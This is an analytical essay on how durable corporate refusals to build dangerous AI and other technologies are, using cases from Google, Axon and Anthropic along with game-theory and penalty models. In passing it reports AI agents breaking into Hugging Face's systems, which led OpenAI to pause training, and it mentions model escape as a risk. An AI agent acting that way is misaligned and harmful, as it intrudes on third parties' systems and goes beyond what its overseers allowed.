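# How durable are corporate refusals to build dangerous AI capabilities?

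## What companies have refused to build, and how to tell whether a refusal lasts

Some chemical firms, arms makers and spyware vendors have announced that they will not make or supply technologies they consider too dangerous, and more recently some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have done the same. On 7 June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The list followed months of controversy over a Pentagon project (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google removed it on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged on 19 September 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, after two years and five months.

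Neither how long a promise stays in writing nor how long a company follows it means much alone. A promise can stay in a document for years because nobody offers the company a reason to break it. A company can also drop the promise and go on behaving as before.

### Kinds of refusal

A corporate refusal is a company's public statement that it will not build, sell or release a certain thing. A company can refuse at one of these stages and carry on at the others. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers refused to build in October 2022, when they pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so, in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022). Microsoft refused to sell in June 2020, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not supply face recognition to US police departments, though the company had been working to improve the technology, according to *Microsoft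 follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020). Axon, the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, refused to release in 2019, when it decided against putting face recognition on its cameras, but it continued to research the technology in the laboratory, as its chief executive told the Associated Press in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado.

The stage at which a company refuses matters because a company that refuses only to release a technology still has it. If its managers change their minds, they have little left to invent. With AI, withholding release also leaves some risks in place. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of people using a model, many of which can be addressed by withholding release, from the risks of merely possessing it, such as theft or the model escaping during internal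 use. Only refusing to train the model removes the risks of possessing it.

Refusals also differ in when they apply. Three companies restricted face recognition in the same week of June 2020, all effective immediately but on different terms. IBM said it would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition software and named no end date, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Amazon barred police use for one year. Microsoft's refusal was to last until the United States had a national law on the subject, grounded in human rights. IBM's came closest to an unconditional refusal because it set no date or event that would end it.

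In a conditional refusal, the company carries on but promises to stop if a stated condition is met, such as proof of harm or a test result. Anthropic's pause pledge was of this kind. An AI company's promise to pause training or release if a model reaches a named danger level without adequate safeguards is a threshold pledge. A company gives up little when it makes such a pledge. Any sacrifice comes later, perhaps under different managers, and somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. The looser the condition, the more that decision matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of his belief that AI can be built safely: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This is also a conditional refusal, but the condition is the company's own belief, which no outsider can check.

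Finally, a company may refuse alone or together with others. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described its 2023 protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting", whereas the six robot makers signed one letter. The companies that made face recognition announcements in 2020 made no joint promise, though the announcements came so close together that they look collective. Brad Smith worried publicly about what would happen if "all of the responsible companies" left the market to firms with fewer scruples. Some companies address that worry with a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its promise if rivals do not match it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's policy had contained such a clause in a footnote. They argue that this made all of its commitments conditional in principle,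 though many readers had taken the pause pledge as binding.

### Surviving words and surviving conduct

A refusal can last as a stated policy that the company keeps in force and does not weaken, or as conduct, meaning the company still does not build what it said it would not. Usually the two go together, but either can outlast the other.

Axon's conduct changed before its stated commitment did. In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon cameras that matched faces against a watch list of 6,341 people and a second list of 724 people with serious warrants. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) called it a turnaround. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, described the trial as early-stage field research and not a product launch. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition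 on body-worn cameras* (2025), a post published as the trial was announced, he wrote that the company's "core commitment remains unchanged", namely to put ethics before deployment, and recast the refusal of 2019 as "not yet". His account has some merit, since Axon was not selling the feature and officers in the trial did not see the matches while on patrol. Still, cameras that had not scanned faces for six years were now scanning them on the street, and a reader who checked only Axon's stated commitment would have missed the change.

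Anthropic, by contrast, announced a delay after dropping its pause pledge. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping it, the company said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amazon also held back for longer than it first promised. Its one-year halt on police sales was due to expire on 10 June 2021, but Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts reported that Amazon had extended it indefinitely. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could add face recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification, though it did not rule out doing so later.

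If harm is the only concern, a company's conduct is what matters. But its stated commitments also let rivals, governments and customers plan around what it will do next, which good conduct alone does not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns by AI companies were only a good first step and that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free" to pause whenever it thought fit. Every company already has that freedom, whereas a promise to pause is valuable because it gives up the freedom to continue.

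### How refusals end

The clearest way for a refusal to end is repeal, in which the company withdraws the statement, but even a repeal can be quiet. When the news agency AFP asked Google about the February 2025 change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

Narrowing is harder to spot, since the company keeps the refusal in name but reduces what it covers. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote on its security standard for more dangerous models. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the standard, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but outsiders had to read the footnotes to judge. Careful drafting can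 also make a refusal narrow from the start. IBM's phrase "general purpose" did not cover software built for a particular purpose.

With a waiver, the company leaves the text of its commitment unchanged but exempts itself in a particular case. Competitor clauses are written to allow this. A company can also broaden such a clause without using it. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's original footnote covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, while the second version covered any rival about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

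A conditional refusal can end without any change to the promise if the company redefines the trigger. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Anthropic (2026) explained that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and a company that learns its test is bad ought to change it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a threshold for that reason or because the old one had become inconvenient.

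A company can also leave a commitment in place but fail to enforce it. Outsiders mostly learn of this when the company reports it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small lapses, including a round of safety tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

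Finally, a refusal can end when ownership changes. Whoever buys a factory, a patent or a trained model acquires the capability, but is not normally bound by the seller's public statements unless a contract or the company's charter provides otherwise.

A refusal can end without being abandoned. If the United States had passed the law Microsoft asked for, the company could have started selling facial recognition to police without breaking its word. An ending counts as abandonment only if it comes before the date or event the company named.

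### Five questions to ask of any refusal

Five questions cover most of the likely reasons one refusal lasts longer than another. They apply equally well to a chemical, a weapon or an AI model. Axon's decision on body cameras shows how they work.

| Question | Why it matters | Axon, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | A free promise is easy to keep. | Police agencies wanted the feature, by Smith's account, but Axon remained the dominant US supplier without it. |
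| Were rivals bound? | If not, they can take the business. | No. Motorola Solutions held back by its own choice and kept its options open. |
| Who could notice a breach? | Nobody can punish what nobody sees. | Anyone, once Axon and the police announced the trial. Few people outside the company could follow its laboratory work. |
| What did a breach cost? | A penalty gives managers a reason to hold firm. | Public criticism, including from the former chair of Axon's own ethics board. |
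| Who could change the promise? | A promise is weaker if the person it binds can rewrite it. | Axon's management. The ethics board could advise, and eight members resigned in 2022 over a plan for a Taser-equipped drone. |

Most of these answers suggest a weak promise, yet Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years, probably largely because the technology was not reliable enough. Axon's ethics board raised that objection in 2019, and once the company believed accuracy had improved, it no longer had its main reason for refusing. A refusal based on a technical defect will probably last only until the defect is fixed.

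It is also easy to misjudge how much a refusal harms a company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay, but one day's share price can't show whether the delay set the company back. Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Traps in reading the record

Many refusals have never been tested by a real offer, order or loss of business. By Brad Smith's own account, Microsoft was not selling face recognition to US police departments when it promised not to, so it gave up only possible future sales. Anthropic's pledge also appears untested. It would have been hardest to keep if Anthropic had to pause while rivals pressed ahead, and the company wrote in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund had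 already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic kept the pledge in writing for two years and five months, but that is poor evidence, in either direction, of how long it would have held out under pressure.

Selective memory also distorts the record. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that people vividly remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but largely forget technologies that nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. His cases mostly concern governments, which have powers that companies lack, but the same pattern should hold for companies, because dropping a famous promise attracts more coverage than keeping a dull one for another year. He also warns that a technology may have been abandoned simply because it looked too costly or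 unworkable, which would be little evidence of restraint. The record can also overstate restraint, because people may still count a refusal as a success after the company has quietly narrowed it or stopped enforcing it.

The remaining difficulty is that many refusals still stand, so their final length is unknown. In a simple model, a company has the same chance *p* of abandoning its refusal each year, so the chance that the refusal survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

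| Yearly risk of abandonment | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years | Half have ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

At a 10% yearly risk of reversal, about two in three refusals would end within a decade. Google's list lasted almost exactly as long as the typical refusal would at that rate, and about 23% of refusals would end as early as Anthropic's pledge did. So these two well-known reversals are compatible with a yearly risk of 10%. We learn little about a refusal's yearly risk from its having lasted four years, because 66% would last that long at a yearly risk of 10% and 41% would at 20%.

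Looking only at refusals that have ended makes the risk seem higher than it is. Google's and Anthropic's refusals lasted about 9.1 years combined, and two endings in 9.1 years is a rate of 22% a year. If three similar refusals, each five years old, were still in force, their 15 years would count too, and the rate would fall to about 8% a year (two endings in 24.1 years). The three extra cases are hypothetical, but the size of the correction is realistic, so a failure rate can't be calculated from broken promises alone.

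Real risks are unlikely to be constant from year to year. They probably jump when a large contract appears or a rival moves first, and may fall once a refusal has become part of how a company recruits and sells. If each of the six robot makers had an independent 10% yearly risk of defecting, the chance that all six would still be keeping the pledge after five years would be only about 4%. Signing together might lower each company's risk, since its rivals have made the same promise, but the first defection could also set off the rest.

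## The view that competition makes refusals give way

One explanation is that refusals end mainly because of competition. A company that refuses alone loses business to companies that don't, until it gives in or becomes irrelevant. Anthropic argued something close to this in February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge. It warned in its new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer carry out research on safety. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

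Kaplan's remark is about the whole world and depends partly on whether others would build the technology anyway. The passage about losing influence makes the narrower claim that restraint defeats its own purpose, because a company that stops gives up the money, staff and standing it hoped to use to make the technology safer.

The heads of two leading AI companies had said similar things a month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Dario Amodei expected AI to outdo humans at everything within a year or two, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it would take more like five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the slower timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the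 World Economic Forum's transcript. He was much less worried about Hassabis. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between the two of them, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". Hassabis also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, but said it would need coordination. On another panel, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

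The people making this argument have an interest in it, because a company that wants to carry on has every reason to say that it can't stop alone. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown, it had just filed confidentially to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. But the argument could still be right, so it is better to look at how competition is supposed to weaken a refusal.

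### Promises that are cheap when made

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best today but will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government tries to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by saying it won't build dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the sensible thing to do, even if the government meant what it said. People foresee this, so they build there anyway.

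A conditional refusal has the same structure. The company gets praise, recruits and goodwill from regulators when it makes the promise. By the time the condition is met, it already has most of these benefits, so a manager who looks only at future consequences will see that the company would lose a lot by keeping the promise and gain little in return.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well. It put its first demanding set of safeguards in place in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". But it wrote that the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Before its models reached those levels, it rewrote the policy, keeping the safeguards it could manage alone and dropping its commitment to the harder ones.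 Dropping a promise is more excusable when keeping it is impossible than when it is inconvenient, and Anthropic's case seems to have involved some of both.

Competitive pressure can also weaken a pledge before anyone rewrites it. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A company in that position can abandon a threshold pledge without ever deciding to, by repeatedly interpreting its own test results generously.

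The usual remedy is a commitment device, such as Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member defended the company's new policy as more flexible than "tying" it to the mast. There is a real case for flexibility when a company has written its rules years ahead of the technology. But Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew the Sirens would sway his judgment, and a company under competitive pressure may likewise find the case for flexibility very convincing.

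### How markets weed out refusers

Unlike time inconsistency, which works by changing managers' minds, selection can make refusals rarer even if every manager keeps every promise. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that the firms that survive competition are those that happen to make profits, whatever their managers intended. If a refusal costs enough revenue, after some years most surviving firms will be ones that never refused.

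Competition could make refusals give way quickly in AI because capability, revenue and computing power reinforce each other. Amodei said at Davos that more computing power makes a model more capable and that a more capable model earns more. He put Anthropic's revenue at about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. A company that holds back a model loses revenue it could have spent on computing power for the next one. Staff who want to work on the best systems may then leave, and so may investors. This should hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, which has other businesses to pay for its research.

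Investors are probably the fastest-acting source of competitive pressure. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks had fallen after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. He called the market reaction a strong incentive against slowing down, even for companies that sincerely want to. But investors were reacting to the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown, so the fall is weak evidence of how they would treat a single company that held back.

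Selection also works less reliably when there are few firms. Average behaviour among hundreds of small manufacturers will shift towards not refusing, but one of four or five AI developers could hold out for a long time if it had a stubborn founder and patient investors.

### When two rivals can both hold back

Martin and Transformer both describe the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than race each other. The numbers below are one company's payoffs for a single period.

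| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 5 | 1 |

If the companies play once, both race and get 1 each. If they play again and again, each can punish the other. Suppose both hold back until one races, after which both race for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Breaking ranks is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

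δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a company gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls when the punishment starts.

If the breach stays hidden for four periods, the company that cheats collects 5 in each of them. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. If the rival notices promptly but cheating yields 9 instead of 5, δ must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75.

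The discount factor reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a period is three months, impatience hardly matters, since at an interest rate of 10% a year a payoff next quarter keeps about 98% of its value. The bigger worry is that one competitor pulls ahead for good and its rival can no longer punish it. Ignoring impatience, the thresholds translate as follows.

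| Case | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Restraint fails if the chance of the game ending each period is above |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking ranks pays 5, rival notices at once | 0.50 | 50% |
| Breaking ranks pays 9, rival notices at once | 0.75 | 25% |
| Breaking ranks pays 5, hidden for four periods | 0.84 | 16% |
| Breaking ranks pays 9, hidden for four periods | 0.93 | 7% |

The 0.5 case resembles a promise not to sell a product. Rivals can see a launch and respond, so even fairly impatient companies can keep to the deal. The 0.75 case is a technology in which being first is worth far more than an ordinary year's profit. The 0.84 case is a promise not to train a model, because a training run can continue in secret for months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever carries on while others pause "could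 inherit the lead". The bottom row describes these conditions. If the companies saw a 10% chance each quarter of somebody winning outright, restraint could survive in the first three cases but not in the fourth.

This is a reason to care about inspection even if everyone has good intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the key step for verifying any agreement on pace as placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. If these evaluators cut the time to discovery from four periods to one, the requirement drops from 0.84 to 0.5 with no change in how much anybody values the future.

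The game also explains why a lone refusal is much weaker than a joint one. Against a rival that always races, a company that holds back gets 0 every period when it could get 1, however patient it is. In a joint refusal, the rival holds back only because the company threatens to start racing again. A competitor clause can be a loophole, but it is also how a company makes that threat. A company that promises to hold back whatever happens gives up the threat, and with it the rival's reason to hold back.

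But patience alone isn't enough. Both companies racing is a stable outcome at every value of δ, so two firms that would each hold back if the other did can still keep racing. Somebody has to propose terms, and Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

### What models of technology races add

The repeated game has two equal players and no accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models unequal teams and a risk of disaster. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, in which case everybody gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much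 they mind losing.

Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut corners whenever *es* is greater than Δ, and the safest the leader can be without losing the race is

*s* = Δ/*e*.

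With a lead of 0.2 and rivals who care only about winning (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rivals mind losing only half as much, it can maintain 0.4. With no lead, the level falls to zero. A company's lead therefore limits how careful it can be, but the same lead allows more safety when the race is less hostile. Anthropic's current policy is similar. According to Williams and Freund, the company will adopt stronger safeguards than its baseline if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

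Extra rivals usually make things worse because they shrink the best team's lead. If each team's capability is drawn at random from a range, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best team and the second best is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

More surprisingly, teams in the model take greater risks when they know one another's capabilities, because a team that can see a close rival knows it has to cut corners. In the repeated game, however, secrecy ruined restraint. The two results are compatible because the first concerns knowledge of how far a company has got, while the second concerns knowledge of whether it is keeping its word. Ideally, rivals would know only whether it is keeping its word. Evaluators inside a company could make this possible by reporting breaches but not progress, though it would be hard to certify that a company had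 stopped at some level without revealing roughly what that level was.

### Would a leader that paused alone really lose?

The argument depends on close rivals, a large prize for the leader and little damage to a company's reputation from breaking its word. The first condition holds in frontier AI, where by Amodei's account the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It doesn't hold in every market. Axon, for example, kept face recognition off its cameras for six years and remained the dominant supplier.

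How much a company would gain by winning the race is much less certain. If AI systems learn to build their own successors, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. Hassabis said at Davos that he didn't expect AI to be a normal technology, but that it was unknown whether AI could do this entirely without humans. His own company, Google DeepMind, is evidence that a lead can be lost and regained. Many people thought it was lagging behind OpenAI a year earlier, and by January 2026 he described it as back at the top. But he credited the depth of Google's research, and a company that depends on patient investors might not get the chance to recover.

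Reputation can be added to the repeated game. If breaking ranks brings a one-off loss of *R*, the requirement falls from 0.5 to (2 − *R*)/(4 − *R*). A loss of 1 lowers it to 0.33, and a loss of 2 removes the temptation to break ranks. Some evidence suggests that reputation matters this much to AI companies, though it comes mostly from Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, competitive selection has not hurt it much, since investors valued it at close to a trillion dollars in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was more skeptical, writing that Anthropic only sometimes makes sacrifices to do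 the right thing.

People who accept most of this reasoning still disagree about a pause by the leading company. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that one company could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would change the front-runner without starting the wider deliberation that is needed. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. A published report saying the risks are too high would not have the same effect if the company carried on anyway. Mowshowitz objects to the idea that a company must stay in front to have influence, because racing for the lead makes its rivals race too. Amodei concedes that setting a good example also works from behind, though less powerfully.

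In the repeated game, the disagreement is about how likely rivals are to follow a pause and how permanent a lost lead would be. Suppose both companies are racing and getting 1 each, and δ is 0.8, so all future periods together are worth four times the present one. One company stops for a period and loses 1. If the rival then joins in for good, the company gains 2 in every later period, worth 8 today. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance of the rival joining is at least 12.5%. If a failed pause would also halve the company's payoff in every later period, the chance has to be at least 30%.

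The signs on the first point are mixed. In June Giansiracusa said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". But Martin reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google endorsed it within a day. Their support made it easier for one company to slow down first, but none of them stopped, and Martin still thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance about the other.

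On the second point, companies have already paused alone, at least briefly. Sam Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay followed no such incident, and Amodei said the company would extend it if needed, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Six weeks would be nearly half a three-month lead. But Anthropic's other research continued, and Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If that is roughly right, Anthropic gave up far less than six weeks of its lead.

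The case against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a company that has a small lead and would stop everything indefinitely, and much weaker for a leader that stops for a fixed time and says it will resume if nobody joins. Lifland's group wants something like this on a larger scale. It would pause AI research and development soon, use the time to seek an international deal, and, if China won't agree, resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. If a company tried a small version, its rivals might use the time to catch up, and its next pause would then persuade fewer people. No frontier developer has publicly reported stopping all its capability research for months while its rivals carried on, so both sides are guessing how much ground a company would lose by doing so.

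## The view that refusals can last, or last long enough for law to follow

The argument from competition is about what a company loses by keeping its word. Economists who study promises have worked more on the losses from breaking one, and they describe several ways to make those losses so large that even a selfish company would keep its promise. Other people concede that a lone refusal probably won't last long, but they think it only needs to last until a law binds every company.

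### Making a promise expensive to break

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", which he saw repeatedly during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, paying even a dollar over $16,000 would leave him worse off than not buying it. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

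A company that refuses a customer is in a similar position. The customer can raise the offer if the company is merely unwilling, but there is nothing to bargain over if the company has dismantled the production line or never trained the model. Schelling's tactic only works if the sacrifice is irreversible and the other side can see it, and most corporate refusals are reversible, since the company can delete the statement it published. Schelling also counted the right to be sued as a useful power for a company, because people would be reluctant to rely on the promises of a firm they couldn't sue. A refusal on a website rarely gives anyone the right to sue.

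Another economist, Oliver Williamson, distinguished threats from commitments in *Credible Commitments* (1983). One side makes a threat to gain an advantage over a rival, while business partners exchange commitments to protect their relationship. Both usually depend on specialised investments that are hard to undo. Williamson called what a partner puts at risk a hostage. For instance, if a supplier builds a plant that is useful to only one customer, the customer might put up something it will lose if it cancels the order. The hostage makes cheating less attractive and may compensate the victim. Offering one also suggests that a company means to keep its word, because a company that planned to break it would be reluctant to put anything at risk.

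A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, because a holder who valued it might invent a breach in order to keep it. A company's reputation mostly fits, since the public can destroy it but can't take it for itself. Rivals, however, gain when a competitor's reputation suffers, so they have a reason to make a minor lapse look like a betrayal. Employees can hold a hostage too. If many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, as Amodei says, the company risks losing them by dropping those practices. It is unclear how many would give up their pay and prospects to leave.

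### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a refusal costs a company $200 million in profit at the end of each year for five years. At a discount rate of 10%, that stream is worth about $758 million today:

200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + … + 200/1.1⁵ ≈ 758.

If the company breaks its promise in secret and the chance that somebody notices is 0.8, its expected loss is 0.8 times the penalty. To deter a company that cares only about money, the penalty must be at least $758 million / 0.8, or about $948 million. The penalty includes every consequence, such as fines, lost customers and departing staff, in today's money. The calculation assumes that the company keeps the profits after it is caught. If discovery ended the sales, a smaller penalty would be enough.

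The forgone profit may also grow. If it starts at $200 million and rises by 50% a year, it is worth about $1.86 billion today, and a penalty of $948 million is much less than deterrence requires.

| Chance that somebody notices | Penalty needed, profit flat at $200 million | Penalty needed, profit growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.76 billion | $1.86 billion |
| 80% | $0.95 billion | $2.32 billion |
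| 50% | $1.52 billion | $3.72 billion |
| 20% | $3.79 billion | $9.29 billion |

The less likely a broken promise is to be detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Cutting the chance of detection from 80% to 20% quadruples the necessary penalty, and if the chance is low enough, the necessary penalty exceeds what the company is worth, so no penalty can deter it. Penalties are therefore a weaker safeguard for a promise not to train a model, which a company can break in secret, than for a promise not to sell one.

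Instead of secretly breaking its promise, a company can repeal it openly, as Google and Anthropic did. Everybody notices, but people usually judge a company less harshly for changing its policy than for lying about it. If an open repeal costs $300 million in goodwill, the company in the example will repeal, however severe the punishment for secret breaches. A deterrent therefore has to apply to open repeal as well, either by making it expensive or by giving somebody else a say in it.

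Managers may not make this calculation for the company as a whole. A manager who expects to leave in two years may count all the new revenue and leave the damage to a successor. Others would refuse however much revenue was at stake, so the calculation overstates the penalty needed, at least while they are in charge.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A single company's reputation is a weak guarantee of its promises because outsiders often can't judge its conduct. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski explain voluntary programmes as clubs that help solve this problem. Members accept costs that the law doesn't impose, and in return they share the programme's good name. Many members can use the name at once, as they would a swimming club's pool, but the organisers can exclude non-members. A customer who can't inspect a chemical plant can at least check whether its owner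 belongs to the programme.

A member gains most by using the programme's good name without meeting its standard. Prakash and Potoski therefore look at whether a programme requires outside audits, publishes the results and punishes members who fall short, if necessary by expelling them. Suppose the standard costs a member $30 million a year and the good name brings in $50 million. Membership is worth a net $20 million a year, and losing it for five years costs about $76 million in present value. Skipping the standard for one year saves $30 million, so the threat of expulsion deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is at least about 40%. If the name brings in only $35 million a year, losing membership costs about $19 million, and a member will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

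A club also has to choose how strict to be. Strict standards make the club's name more valuable but discourage companies from joining. Lenient standards attract more members, but outsiders can learn very little from those members' conduct. With a dangerous technology, the companies most worth recruiting are probably the least willing to accept strict terms.

By 2024, sixteen AI companies had said they would publish safety frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The companies shared a label but had little outside oversight or enforcement, so they lacked most of what makes a club work. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A club that could expel members would penalize the first company to loosen its standard, but without that penalty, Anthropic's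 revision may just have made it easier for the others to loosen theirs.

### Refusals as a bridge to law

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer, has made the most detailed case for promises that only need to hold for a while. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted that September, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time. He disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

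Karnofsky's own views were more radical than the policies he promoted. *We're Not Ready* (2023) says that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI systems more capable. He put the chance of AI transforming the world within a few years above 10%. But he didn't think a large coalition would support such a pause, and he feared that campaigning for one would produce a partial pause, in which the people most worried about the risks dropped out of AI development and the rest raced ahead. He thought more people could agree on what conditions would justify a pause.

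Karnofsky calls rules of this kind if-then commitments. AI companies' threshold pledges are one example, but a government could impose the same rule by law. In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that can coach someone without specialist training through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested that the threshold might be a chance of success above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A company with such a model could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

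Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can accept the same one. Those who think the capability is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than some testing until then, while those who expect it next year expect safeguards next year. Because tests are imperfect, the commitment can take effect when a model seems close to having the capability.

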